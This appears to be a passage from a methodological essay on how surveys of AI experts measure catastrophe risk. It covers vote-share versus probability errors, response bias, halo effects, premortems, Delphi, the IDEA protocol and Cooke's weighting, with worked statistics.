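The institute made a separate mistake when it first published the results, reporting the 23% as the probability that experts gave to rapid progress. The panelists had predicted a share of votes, which can differ greatly from a probability. For example, an election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

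The difference can be large. Suppose an expert thinks that rapid progress has a probability p, that 90% of the panel would recognise it if it happened, and that 10% would choose the rapid scenario even if it did not. The expert should then predict an average vote share of

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p).

If the prediction is 23%, p is about 16%. If the expert thinks the panel is less reliable and replaces 90% and 10% with 80% and 20%, the same prediction implies that p is 5%. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate could also predict 23%, because they expect some colleagues to judge it differently.

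Bouchard gave an example that suggests the question is ambiguous. A panelist thinks there is a 51% chance that AI will transform the world before 2031 and a 49% chance that it will barely improve. In the first case nearly everyone would vote for rapid progress, and in the second nearly nobody would. The panelist could answer 100%, the most likely result, or 51%, the average, so two people with identical beliefs could give different answers.

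Murphy defended asking about a future vote because its result gives the institute something definite to score forecasts against, so it can reward accurate ones. That is a sensible reason to ask about votes, but a vote share is not a probability. By early December 2025, after criticism from Bouchard and the blogger titotal, the institute had corrected its report. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the new wording, in which the average expert thinks that 23% of panelists will say the world is closest to the rapid scenario. The press had already repeated the earlier reading, for example in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

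In the spring of 2026, experts avoided the problem by estimating the probability that more than half the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence existed before 2100. The median estimate was 80%. This is a real probability, but it concerns the panel's verdict rather than AI itself.

### Who takes part

A survey can also mislead if people with certain opinions are more likely to answer. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. He objected that some required respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at every task. The article also reports that Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher, took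 part but regretted it, partly because the questions about extinction did not specify how it would happen.

The results partly address Dietterich's objection. Only the question about long-run impact made that assumption, yet its median answer was no higher than those for the three questions about extinction. Van Erven's complaint is harder to address, because the version that did specify a mechanism produced the highest answers.

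AI Impacts argues that few people left because of the questions. Of those who answered at least one, 95% reached the end, and 90% of those who saw the most frequently skipped question answered it. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only the first three pages, and extinction first appeared on the third.

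These figures say little about the 85% of invited researchers who never took part. Among those who did, 58% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. The median for everyone invited would drop below 5% if fewer than 48.6% of the others would have said the same, because

0.15 × 0.58 + 0.85 × 0.486 = 0.50.

A difference of less than ten percentage points between the two groups would therefore be enough. Nobody knows whether such a difference exists, or which direction it would go. Women were less likely to respond and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to respond, but they gave higher estimates of the likelihood of extinction or disempowerment.

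A survey's results also depend on whom it invites. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticised the survey for leaving out the main conferences on AI ethics. Researchers at those conferences might have been more worried about discrimination and less worried about extinction. The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues found little concern about existential risk, but its response rate was only 4%, so it is not clearly more representative.

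### What respondents read first

In February 2026, the organisers of that year's Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety, surveyed attendees. The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median probability of 25% that humanity would die out or permanently lose power before 2100. Most (73%) wanted "more" or "much more" work on the danger of people using AI to seize power. On average, they slightly favoured spending less on preventing takeover by misaligned AI.

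One critic described this as an echo chamber. The organisers had invited people who largely shared their outlook, and had recommended memos by prominent figures, several of which argued for more attention to human takeovers. They then presented the attendees' agreement as the view of leaders in the field. The critic also thought the question was unclear, since some people may have wanted more money for everything while others were dividing a fixed budget.

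An organiser accepted that the memos could have had some effect, but thought the critic exaggerated it. Many attendees had considered these questions long before, and many had probably completed the survey before reading the memos, though the organiser did not have full data on this. If the survey recorded when each person answered, the organisers could compare early and late responses, although people who answer early may differ in other ways.

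Rating several dangers before estimating the chance of extinction might have a similar effect. AI Impacts asked all its respondents about extinction-like outcomes. It showed half of them a list of AI concerns, such as misinformation and inequality, before any question mentioned extinction. The anonymised data are public, so an analyst could check whether those who rated the concerns gave higher probabilities. This would be one of the few available tests of whether thinking about causes changes the outcome AI experts expect.

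### Which effects could look like a halo effect?

An effect that changes everyone's answers by the same amount cannot create a link between outcome expectations and importance ratings. If asking for odds divided every expert's p(doom) by a thousand, the most pessimistic experts would still be the most pessimistic, and their 1-to-5 ratings of weak oversight need not change. An anchor that made all panelists expect faster progress would also leave their order unchanged. The vote-share mistake changed only how readers interpreted the answers.

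Effects that differ between people are more troublesome. In the 2023 survey, each researcher kept the same format for every question about dates. Those who gave probabilities for set years would therefore tend to give later dates for everything, as if they were generally sceptical about AI. Suppose two dates are unrelated among people who receive the same format, but one format makes both dates later by one standard deviation. If half the sample receives each format, the two dates will have a correlation across the whole sample of

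0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.2.

This false link disappears if the analyst examines each format separately. The effect of a persuasive memo is harder to remove. If only some people read a memo arguing that disaster is likely and that weak oversight would be a major cause, those readers may give higher answers to both questions, which would create a link between the answers. If everyone reads it and reacts in the same way, the averages rise but the memo creates no link.

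Differences in how respondents interpret a question could have the same effect, but there would be no record of each person's interpretation. A respondent who takes "advanced AI" to mean a very powerful system throughout a survey may give a high p(doom) and also rate loss of control as very important. Another, who takes it to mean a slightly better chatbot, may give low answers to both. The two answers would be correlated even if neither person's p(doom) had influenced their rating of loss of control.

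## How should questions about causes of failure and success be designed?

Survey designers can prevent some differences in interpretation by replacing the word "important" with a stated change in probability. For example, they could describe one future in which every leading AI developer must pass an independent safety inspection before releasing a new model, and another that is identical except that no government requires inspections. Each expert gives the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 in both futures, and the researchers subtract one from the other. If an expert answers 6% with inspections and 9% without them, the lack of inspections adds three percentage points to that expert's estimate.

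Asking experts for p(doom) both with and without required inspections stops one expert from rating the difference a factor makes while another rates its share of the risk. Unlike a rating of 4 out of 5, the answers can also be checked for consistency. If an expert gives 6% for one future and 9% for the other, their overall p(doom) should lie between the two, as long as inspections must be either required or not. But an expert may assume that governments which require inspections also take AI seriously in other ways, so the question should say that their other policies are the same in both futures.

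Even with a clear definition, pessimists and optimists may give different answers without being biased. Suppose five experts agree that weak oversight triples the odds of catastrophe (the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not). They disagree only about how dangerous AI would be with strong oversight.

| Catastrophe with strong oversight | Catastrophe with weak oversight | Increase in percentage points |
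|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 1.9 |
| 10% | 25% | 15 |
| 50% | 75% | 25 |
| 90% | 96.4% | 6.4 |
| 99% | 99.7% | 0.7 |

The increase is largest for the expert whose p(doom) is in the middle, so a simple correlation between p(doom) and the increase could be positive, negative or close to zero, depending on who takes part. Researchers should therefore compare changes in odds as well as percentage points. Rounding can distort both measures when probabilities are small. An expert who thinks a factor raises the risk from 1.4% to 1.6%, but answers in whole numbers, will report 1% and 2% and appear to think that the factor doubles the risk.

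### Multiplying two ratings

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025) partly followed this approach when it asked 53 experts which areas of technical research would do most to make AI reliable and secure. Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about an area on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The first, which measured importance, was that solving the area's main problems, and using the solutions, would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage). The second, which measured tractability, or how easy it is to make progress, was that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable advances.

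The thresholds make the answers easier to compare than ratings of "importance" would be. However, respondents still had to decide what "significantly" meant, and their level of agreement could reflect either the size of the effect or how sure they were of it. Someone certain that an area would reduce the risk by a tenth might strongly agree, while someone who thinks it could halve the risk, but is unsure, might only agree.

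O'Brien and colleagues then multiplied each area's average importance by its average tractability to get a "promise" score out of 25. The highest score was 21.25 (5.00 × 4.25), for research on forecasting what new abilities AI models will gain as they get larger.

Multiplying scores for importance and tractability could magnify a halo effect. Suppose an area deserves a 3 for both, but respondents' favourable impression of it leads them to give it a 4 for both. Each score rises by a third, but the product rises by 78%, from 9 to 16. The area would overtake one that deserved and received a 5 and a 3, for a product of 15. An unfavourable impression that lowered both scores to 2 would cut the product by 56%, to 4. If researchers added the two scores instead, the favourable impression would raise the total by only 33%.

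A halo effect could have influenced the survey ratings, but there is no direct evidence that it did. O'Brien and colleagues encouraged respondents to rate only areas they knew well. Because the answers were anonymous, the researchers could not check whether respondents favoured their own research. All but one of the 53 respondents gave at least one area a 4 or more for both importance and tractability. A halo effect could explain this, but people also have good reason to specialise in important areas where they can make progress.

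Some results are evidence against a strong halo effect. Research on controlling access to AI systems averaged 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability, and research on secure supply chains averaged 4.57 and 3.00. Respondents who relied on one general impression would probably have given the two qualities more similar ratings. But these were the largest gaps among the 76 areas with enough ratings to analyse, and only four people rated access control, so chance may have contributed.

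Small numbers of raters also make the ranking fragile. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all of them gave it a 5. If one had given it a 4, the area would have scored 19.8 and ranked third.

The researchers could ask a random half of the experts in each area about importance and the other half about tractability, so that no one person's impression could raise both scores. Enthusiasm shared by the whole field would still raise both averages. The researchers could also ask a third group to rate both qualities, and check whether the two scores are more strongly correlated when they come from the same people. Any extra correlation would come from something about the individual raters, such as a general impression or a habit of giving high scores.

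### Changing the order of the ratings

Another way to keep ratings separate is to score one quality in every case before scoring the next quality. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Daniel Kahneman describes marking exams in which each student wrote two essays. He noticed that a good first essay made him more generous to the second, so he began marking everyone's first essay before reading any of the second ones. His two marks for the same student then differed more often. This was one teacher's experience rather than an experiment, but it is consistent with research on halo effects.

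A survey can use this method if it covers several scenarios. Suppose experts rate six risk factors in each of four scenarios. If they rate all six factors in one scenario before moving to the next, they may decide that the scenario is a bad one and score every factor accordingly. If they rate weak oversight in all four scenarios, and then a race between developers in all four, they have to compare oversight across scenarios. They may exaggerate the differences because the scenarios are side by side. The method also cannot remove an expert's general pessimism about AI, which would raise the ratings in every scenario.

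Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony recommend a fuller procedure, the mediating assessments protocol, in MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*. A company considering an acquisition would first list the separate judgements on which the decision depends, such as the quality of the other company's managers and the likely savings. People then make each judgement as independently as possible from the relevant evidence. The decision-makers discuss the judgements one by one before forming an overall view, and they may use intuition only at that last stage. According to the NZ Herald, Kahneman described one of the main purposes as "basically to delay intuition".

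The best-known evidence comes from the Israeli army's interviews with recruits, which Kahneman redesigned in the 1950s. The old interviews had been almost useless for predicting who would become a good soldier. In the new ones, interviewers had to score six traits one at a time, using factual questions, before giving an overall impression. The sum of the six scores predicted performance much better than the old interviews had and, to Kahneman's surprise, so did the overall impression.

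This supports delaying an overall judgement, but it does not test the whole protocol. *The Mediating Assessments Protocol*, an extract from the book *Noise*, also explains that the protocol was meant mainly to reduce noise, and reducing noise does not necessarily reduce shared bias.

The equivalent for AI would be to ask experts for p(doom) only after they have rated the separate causes. Experts who already have a p(doom) could still base their ratings on it. Rating the causes first may also change their p(doom), because explaining how something could happen tends to make it seem more likely. Researchers could ask a random half of the experts for p(doom) before the ratings and the other half after. If p(doom) were more closely related to the ratings among those asked for it first, stating it probably led them to adjust their ratings to fit, although the ratings could also have influenced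 p(doom) among those asked for it last.

Instead of asking experts for an overall judgement, researchers could combine the separate ratings with a formula. Soll, Milkman and Payne (2016) report that even formulas that give every input equal weight often beat experts' overall judgements. But researchers have tested such formulas in settings where they could check the results, such as graduate admissions. AI experts also disagree about whether a catastrophe requires many failures or only one, and adding up the ratings would fit neither view.

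### Making experts choose

People who rate factors freely can call all of them very important. Forced choice prevents this by making them decide which of two or more factors matters most. In best-worst scaling, a version that Jordan Louviere developed in the late 1980s, respondents see a series of small sets of items and choose the most and least important item in each.

In best-worst scaling, seven risk factors can be arranged in seven sets of three, so that each factor appears three times and each pair appears together once. The expert chooses the most and least important factor in each set. A factor's score is the number of times it is chosen as most important minus the number of times it is chosen as least important, so it ranges from −3 to 3. Suppose a pessimist would rate the seven factors 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3 out of 10, and an optimist would rate each one two points lower. With best-worst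 scaling, both would make the same choices, so each factor would get the same score from both.

The method therefore removes any tendency to give high or low ratings, whether it comes from a halo effect, a habit of using high numbers or a sincere belief that everything is dangerous. This makes it useful for ranking causes, but it can't be used to measure how common halo effects are. It also can't show whether an expert thinks the top-ranked factor raises the risk by 20 percentage points or by 0.001. Researchers could add a question about the size of the effect for one or two factors.

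Much of the evidence for forced choice concerns deliberate exaggeration. In 2019 Mengyang Cao and Fritz Drasgow pooled studies of forced-choice personality tests and found that people inflated their scores only slightly when they had a motive to look good. AI experts are not usually trying to deceive anyone, and no experiment seems to have tested whether best-worst scaling reduces halo effects in their ratings. Shifting every factor's rating equally cannot change the best-worst scores, but a general impression may raise some factors more than others. For example, a pessimist who distrusts AI companies might exaggerate only the factors that involve those companies.

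### Considering the opposite

Experts could also try to correct their own judgements. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston revisited the finding that people on both sides of the death penalty debate prefer studies that support their view. They told some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the same study equally good or bad if it had reached the opposite conclusion. Telling students to be objective had little effect. The students who considered the opposite result judged the studies on each side more evenly, and their views did not become more extreme.

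The general instruction may have failed because people don't know when they are biased. Soll and colleagues note that people often detect biases in others but miss the same ones in themselves. Nisbett and Wilson found this too when they asked students about the Belgian instructor. A survey should therefore give experts something specific to do. For example, after an expert rates current oversight as very weak, the survey could ask, "Would you have judged the same laws and inspections this way if you expected AI to turn out well?"

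Explaining one possible outcome of an event can bias people's judgements of how likely it is. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found in 1995 that explaining a second outcome as well reduced this bias. The second outcome had to be plausible, but it didn't have to be the opposite of the first. Someone with a p(doom) of 90% may find it hard to take a utopia seriously, so it might work better to ask them to explain a future in which progress stalls, or in which AI causes several serious accidents but no catastrophe.

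Both experiments tested whether judgements moved or became more even-handed, not whether they were right. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a study in which medical students suggested a wider range of diagnoses after using a technique that made them explain their reasoning, but it was unclear whether their diagnoses became more accurate. An AI expert with good reasons for an extreme view could become more moderate but less accurate. The exercise may also backfire if a pessimist tries to explain how AI could go well and can't think of anything.

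### What does a premortem improve?

In 2007 the psychologist Gary Klein popularised the premortem, in which team members imagine that their project has failed and explain why. He presented it as a way for people to raise doubts they might otherwise keep to themselves. According to *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (2023), ten teams of game developers used premortems and came up with an average of 17.8 different reasons why their projects might fail. Before asking anyone to rate risk factors, survey designers could use premortems to find ones they had not thought of.

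Many descriptions of the premortem exaggerate the result of one experiment. Klein, in *Performing a Project Premortem*, wrote that imagining an event has already occurred improves the "ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%", citing a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. But as Collins points out in *The premortem*, the three researchers found that people gave about 30% more reasons, and did not assess whether the reasons were good. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow* describes the result as a 30% improvement in the accuracy of identifying future outcomes, rather than the reasons for them.

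Listing more reasons for failure does not necessarily produce better ones. Suppose a team lists ten reasons, four of which are real dangers. If a premortem adds three wrong reasons, the list grows by 30%, but the share of real dangers falls from 40% to 31%.

Mitchell and colleagues also tested whether it matters if people look back at an event or forward to it. They concluded that certainty made the difference, because people gave more reasons for an event they treated as certain than for one they thought might happen, whether it lay in the past or the future. Experts surveyed about AI may therefore list more causes if they are told to assume a catastrophe has occurred than if they are asked how one might occur, even if they are equally worried in both cases.

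In 2010 Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested how premortems affect confidence. As Collins describes, 178 students used one of five methods to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. The premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or only its cons. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

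Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with, and nobody knew whether the lockdown plan would have worked. The later recovery also shows that timing matters. Experts who gave their p(doom) immediately after a premortem on AI might give a higher figure than experts who first discussed how to prevent the failures.

Collins also describes a 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff, which is better evidence that premortems can improve the reasons themselves. They gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Teams of four to six had 45 minutes to identify risks, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. Senior academics scored the risks without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and were better at finding serious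 problems that the planners of a similar real project had missed. However, the experiment used only one plan, and researchers cannot make the same comparison for an AI catastrophe that has not happened.

### Asking about success as well

Asking only about failure can make people more pessimistic, and asking about success does not always offset this. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) gave 53 students a university's plan for dealing with a security breach. Some imagined that the plan had completely failed, some that it had completely succeeded, and a control group did an unrelated task. Only the students who imagined failure differed from the control group, becoming less confident. Students may already have assumed that the plan would work, so imagining success gave them little new to think about. For an AI expert who expects a catastrophe, imagining success might have the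 larger effect.

Imagining failure may also change the kinds of causes people give. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four studies with 2,345 people. Participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves a health goal, or estimated how many anagrams they could solve. Some then explained an imagined failure and others an imagined success. Those who imagined failure were less confident, but more likely to blame things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. They were no more likely to do anything to improve their results.

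Employees of an AI company might similarly blame foreign competitors and slow governments when asked why AI went badly, but credit their own safety research when asked why it went well. A list of risk factors based only on answers to the first question would then include too little about the company's own decisions. Academics are less likely to answer this way because they are not explaining their own performance.

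A focus on failure can also distort decisions. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have used premortems in government, warn that some participants may weaken a plan in a "futile effort to minimize all risk", and that a plan with very little risk may have little benefit. Similarly, experts who discuss only how AI could fail may recommend delaying a medical use of AI without considering how many patients it would help.

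Some versions of the exercise also consider success. Farnam Street describes one in which half of a group explains why a plan was a disaster and the other half why it was a triumph. ShadowBox Training's *The Power of Pre-mortems*, a course taught by Klein, now includes a variation called the "Success Scan".

Asking about both outcomes also provides a check on each expert's answers. If success simply means avoiding catastrophe, its probability is 1 minus the probability of catastrophe. A factor must then change the two probabilities by the same amount in opposite directions:

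P(success without the factor) − P(success with it) = P(catastrophe with it) − P(catastrophe without it).

If an expert thinks that weak oversight raises the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 30%, they must also think that strong oversight raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 70% to 90%. A survey can check whether wording affects answers by asking the second question on a later page. If the expert then gives a rise from 70% to 78%, the wording has affected at least one of the answers. This check does not work if success means something better than survival, such as an end to poverty, because a factor could then reduce the chance of catastrophe without making success much more likely.

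### An experiment on AI experts

Researchers could combine several of these techniques to test whether an expected outcome changes how AI experts rate its causes. A few weeks before the experiment, they would ask each expert for the probability of very good and very bad outcomes from AI by 2100, among questions on other subjects. The delay would make it harder for experts to remember their answers and match their ratings to them.

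The researchers would then randomly assign the experts to two groups, with similar numbers of optimists and pessimists in each. One group would spend ten minutes explaining why AI had turned out very badly by 2050, and the other why it had turned out very well. Both groups should write about the same year. *Temporal Perspective and Attributions* describes a similar experiment in which people imagined success or failure in the past, present or future, and reports that the stability of the causes they gave shifted over time.

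Afterwards, all the experts would answer the same questions about the real future. The instructions would have to make clear that the story was an exercise and that experts should no longer assume its ending. Otherwise, an expert in the failure group could reasonably rate weak oversight as more likely, because a catastrophe is more likely in a world with weak oversight.

The stories create another problem because an expert who has just explained how weak oversight led to disaster will think of that cause more easily, and the two groups would choose different causes to write about. To reduce this problem, the researchers could tell both groups to explain their future through government oversight, which failed in one future and succeeded in the other. Ratings of oversight would then provide little evidence about a halo effect, but the researchers could compare ratings of factors that neither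 group had been told to write about, such as a race between developers or the difficulty of teaching an AI human values.

The questionnaire should also include irrelevant items. Some could be factors that almost nobody thinks could cause a catastrophe, such as the number of AI conferences in Europe. These cannot reveal a difference if everyone gives them the lowest possible score, so the researchers would also need questions that have many reasonable answers but no connection with the stories, like Heninger's question about the Asian monsoon.

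Finally, the experts would judge some items where a higher number is better, such as the chance that safety research succeeds. A group that simply uses higher numbers would give higher answers to these too, while a group with a gloomy impression should give lower ones. The table shows how the group that explained failure should differ from the group that explained success.

| What the experts judge | If a general impression spreads | If the group merely uses higher numbers | If experts keep a consistent view |
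|---|---|---|---|
| Causes of failure that the stories did not concern | Higher | Higher | No difference |
| How much the monsoon will weaken | Higher | Higher | No difference |
| Chance that safety research succeeds | Lower | Higher | No difference |

A halo effect would be the best explanation if the failure group gave gloomier answers throughout, including to the irrelevant questions. A consistent worldview would be a better explanation if the stories made no difference to these answers, but the p(doom) values from weeks earlier were still related to the ratings of relevant causes. An invented story provides no new evidence about AI, so someone with a settled view has no reason to change it.

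A result between the two would be harder to interpret. If the failure group gave higher ratings to the race between developers but the same answers about the monsoon, a general impression of AI could have spread to every question about AI but not to other questions. Alternatively, while explaining how oversight failed, some experts might have noticed a good argument that governments handle new technologies badly, which is also relevant to a race. Reading their explanations would help the researchers judge which was more likely.

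The experts should also give their p(doom) again at the end. If the two groups give similar figures, the stories were probably too weak to change anyone's expectations, so similar ratings would not count against a halo effect. Field's short passages about technological risks had this problem.

The experiment would not need an enormous sample. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points between the groups, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. With a single question, each group would need about

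2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.3² = 174 experts.

If the researchers instead averaged each expert's answers to ten questions, and the answers to any two questions had a correlation of 0.36, the variance of that average would be (1 + 9 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.424 times the variance of a single answer. Each group would then need about 174 × 0.424 = 74 experts, or 148 in total, which is fewer than the 272 on the MIT panel.

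Even a clear result would apply most directly to expectations created by a ten-minute exercise. An expert's own pessimism may affect ratings more strongly because it has lasted for years, or less strongly because the expert has had time to think about each cause separately. To study this, the researchers could add a third group that writes about an unrelated subject and check whether those experts' earlier p(doom) values predict their answers to the irrelevant questions. A correlation could still come from a habit of giving high numbers, so the researchers should also check that experts with higher p(doom) values don't give higher chances that safety research will succeed.

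## How should experts' judgements be collected, combined and checked?

Experts give conflicting answers even to clear questions, so researchers have to decide how to turn those answers into an estimate. In fields such as nuclear safety, they use expert elicitation, a formal procedure for collecting and combining experts' quantitative judgements. A good procedure can clear up misunderstandings, discourage overconfidence and average out much of the random variation between answers, but it cannot correct a bias that the whole panel shares. A panel made up mostly of pessimists, or mostly of optimists, could easily have such a bias.

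### Delphi

In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously. An organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts may then revise their answers. After a few rounds, the organiser reports the median or mean of the final answers. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous or forceful expert to sway the rest, and reading each other's reasons helps experts notice that they have misread a question or overlooked a fact.

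In an early experiment published in 1963, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation asked seven experts to estimate how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After five questionnaires, the range was 167 to 360. Nobody could check whether the true number lay within the narrower range, and agreement alone is poor evidence of accuracy because people may shift their answers towards the group's.

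Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments in which the right answers were known. Delphi groups did better than a plain average of separate answers in 12 of 16 comparisons, worse in two and equally well in two. They also did better than ordinary discussion groups in five of eight comparisons. However, many of these experiments asked students general-knowledge questions, which is very different from asking specialists to judge an unprecedented catastrophe.

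### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) is a variant of Delphi in which the experts talk to each other. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was adapted to AI. The experts first make estimates alone, then discuss one another's figures and reasons. They then make a second set of estimates in private, which the organisers combine.

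For each quantity, an expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. People asked for a 90% range tend to make it too narrow, and letting them choose their own confidence level seems to reduce this. Organisers can then stretch every range to the same confidence level. If an expert's best guess is 30%, with 60% confidence in a range of 20% to 40%, organisers multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, which gives a 90% range of 15% to 45%.

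In a test published in 2018, Victoria Hemming and colleagues asked 76 people, in eight groups, to forecast 14 measurements and events on the Great Barrier Reef. The groups' combined estimates were nearly always better than those of individual members, and estimates improved in the second round, after discussion. The discussion may not explain all of that improvement, since people also had more time to think. But it did clear up ambiguous wording, which would help in AI surveys, where some people may take "advanced AI" to mean a chatbot and others something more capable.

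### Cooke's classical model

Delphi and IDEA usually give every expert the same weight. In 1991 Roger Cooke proposed what is now called the classical model, which gives more weight to experts who do well on calibration questions, whose answers the researchers know but the experts don't.

For each calibration question, an expert names a low, a middle and a high value, with a 5%, 50% and 95% chance that the truth lies below them. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should find that the truth falls below the low value once, between the low and middle values nine times, between the middle and high values nine times, and above the high value once. If sᵢ is the share of answers that actually falls in each interval, and pᵢ is the share that should, the mismatch is

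I = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ).

If an expert is well calibrated, 2NI roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, where N is the number of questions. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. The information score is higher when the expert's ranges are narrow compared with the span of plausible answers. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores.

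The table shows three imaginary experts who answer 20 questions. The calibration scores follow from the formula, and the information scores are made up.

| Expert | Truths in each interval | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 51% |
| Slightly overconfident | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 1.5 | 0.93 | 48% |
| Very overconfident | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 2.0 | 0.012 | 1% |

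The very overconfident expert has the narrowest ranges but almost no influence. Cooke's method also allows a cutoff for the calibration score, and a cutoff of 0.05 would remove this expert.

Researchers disagree about how much the weights improve accuracy. In 2008 Robert Clemen objected that Cooke had tested the weights on the same questions he had used to set them, which gives them an automatic advantage. When Clemen tested them on questions left out of the calculation, they did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke replied by setting the weights with 80% of the questions in each study and testing them on the rest. The weights did better than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies.

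That is too many to be luck, but the measure of success was again calibration multiplied by information. The weighted combinations were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones but only about three-quarters as well calibrated, so the gain came from narrower ranges. For a risk that nobody has observed, it would be strange to accept worse calibration to get a more precise answer.

### When everybody makes the same mistake

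Suppose each expert's error has variance σ², and any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ. The error of the average of n experts then has a variance of

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

If experts' errors are uncorrelated, averaging 100 judgements reduces the error variance from σ² to 0.01σ². If the correlation between errors is 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.505σ², about the same as averaging two independent experts. Adding another thousand experts would make almost no difference.

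An analyst can't detect a shared error from the spread of the experts' answers, because it shifts all the answers together. With σ² equal to 1 and a correlation of 0.5, half the variance is common to the whole panel. The spread reflects only the other half, so an analyst who relied on it would calculate a standard error of √(0.5/100) = 0.07 for a panel of 100. The true standard error is √0.505 = 0.71, about ten times as large.

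None of the three procedures solves the problem of shared error. Delphi participants see a summary of opinions that already contain the error, and an IDEA discussion among like-minded experts may even strengthen it. Cooke's weights can help if some experts are less biased than others and the calibration questions reveal it. But a weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest answers, so if every answer is too high, the average will be too. Calibration questions about past benchmark scores may also not trigger a bias that appears only when people think about catastrophe.

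Recruiting people who are likely to make different mistakes helps more than recruiting more people. If ten experts' errors have a correlation of 0.1, the average of their judgements is about as accurate as the average from five independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5, no number of experts would reach that accuracy.

### The 2026 Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues ran the MIT panel of 272 experts as a three-round Delphi between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed every round. For each risk they knew well, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once for a "business as usual" future and once for a future in which governments and organisations take "pragmatic and cost-effective" steps to reduce the risks.

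Average severity fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points on the five-point scale for all 24 risks when experts assumed these steps were taken. The average chance of catastrophe remained above 10% for five risks, including environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%).

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic steps | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
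| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Race between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

Saeri and colleagues point out that larger risks can fall further, but that doesn't explain the difference between the last two rows, because concentration of power started slightly higher and fell less. The experts apparently thought that practical steps would do more about a race than about concentrated power. One explained that the companies building AI are also best placed to profit from it, so their advantage reinforces itself. A panel that answered only from a general dread of AI would have had little reason to distinguish between the two risks. However, different experts rated each risk, which could also have produced a gap.

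The panel considered users and the public the most vulnerable to AI risks, and assigned most of the responsibility for addressing those risks to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI. When all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most, no more than 27% chose any one risk. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on that list but twentieth for severity. Either the experts worry about things that the severity scale does not measure, or they judge risks outside their own field differently.

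The paper reports the final ratings but not how much they changed between rounds, so readers cannot tell how much the experts learned from each other. In later rounds, the questionnaire filled in each expert's earlier answers. This saved effort, but an unchanged rating could mean either that the expert had considered the other arguments and rejected them or that they had clicked past the question. Anyone who uses the public data to study the changes will have to allow for this.

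Saeri and colleagues give a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities. The interval reflects how much the experts differed, so it does not cover an error they had in common. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

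Readers also can't combine the 24 figures into a total, because the survey didn't ask how likely the risks were to occur together. If 18 separate risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85%. If the surveyed risks nearly always occurred together, the total could be little more than the 21.5% for the largest risk.

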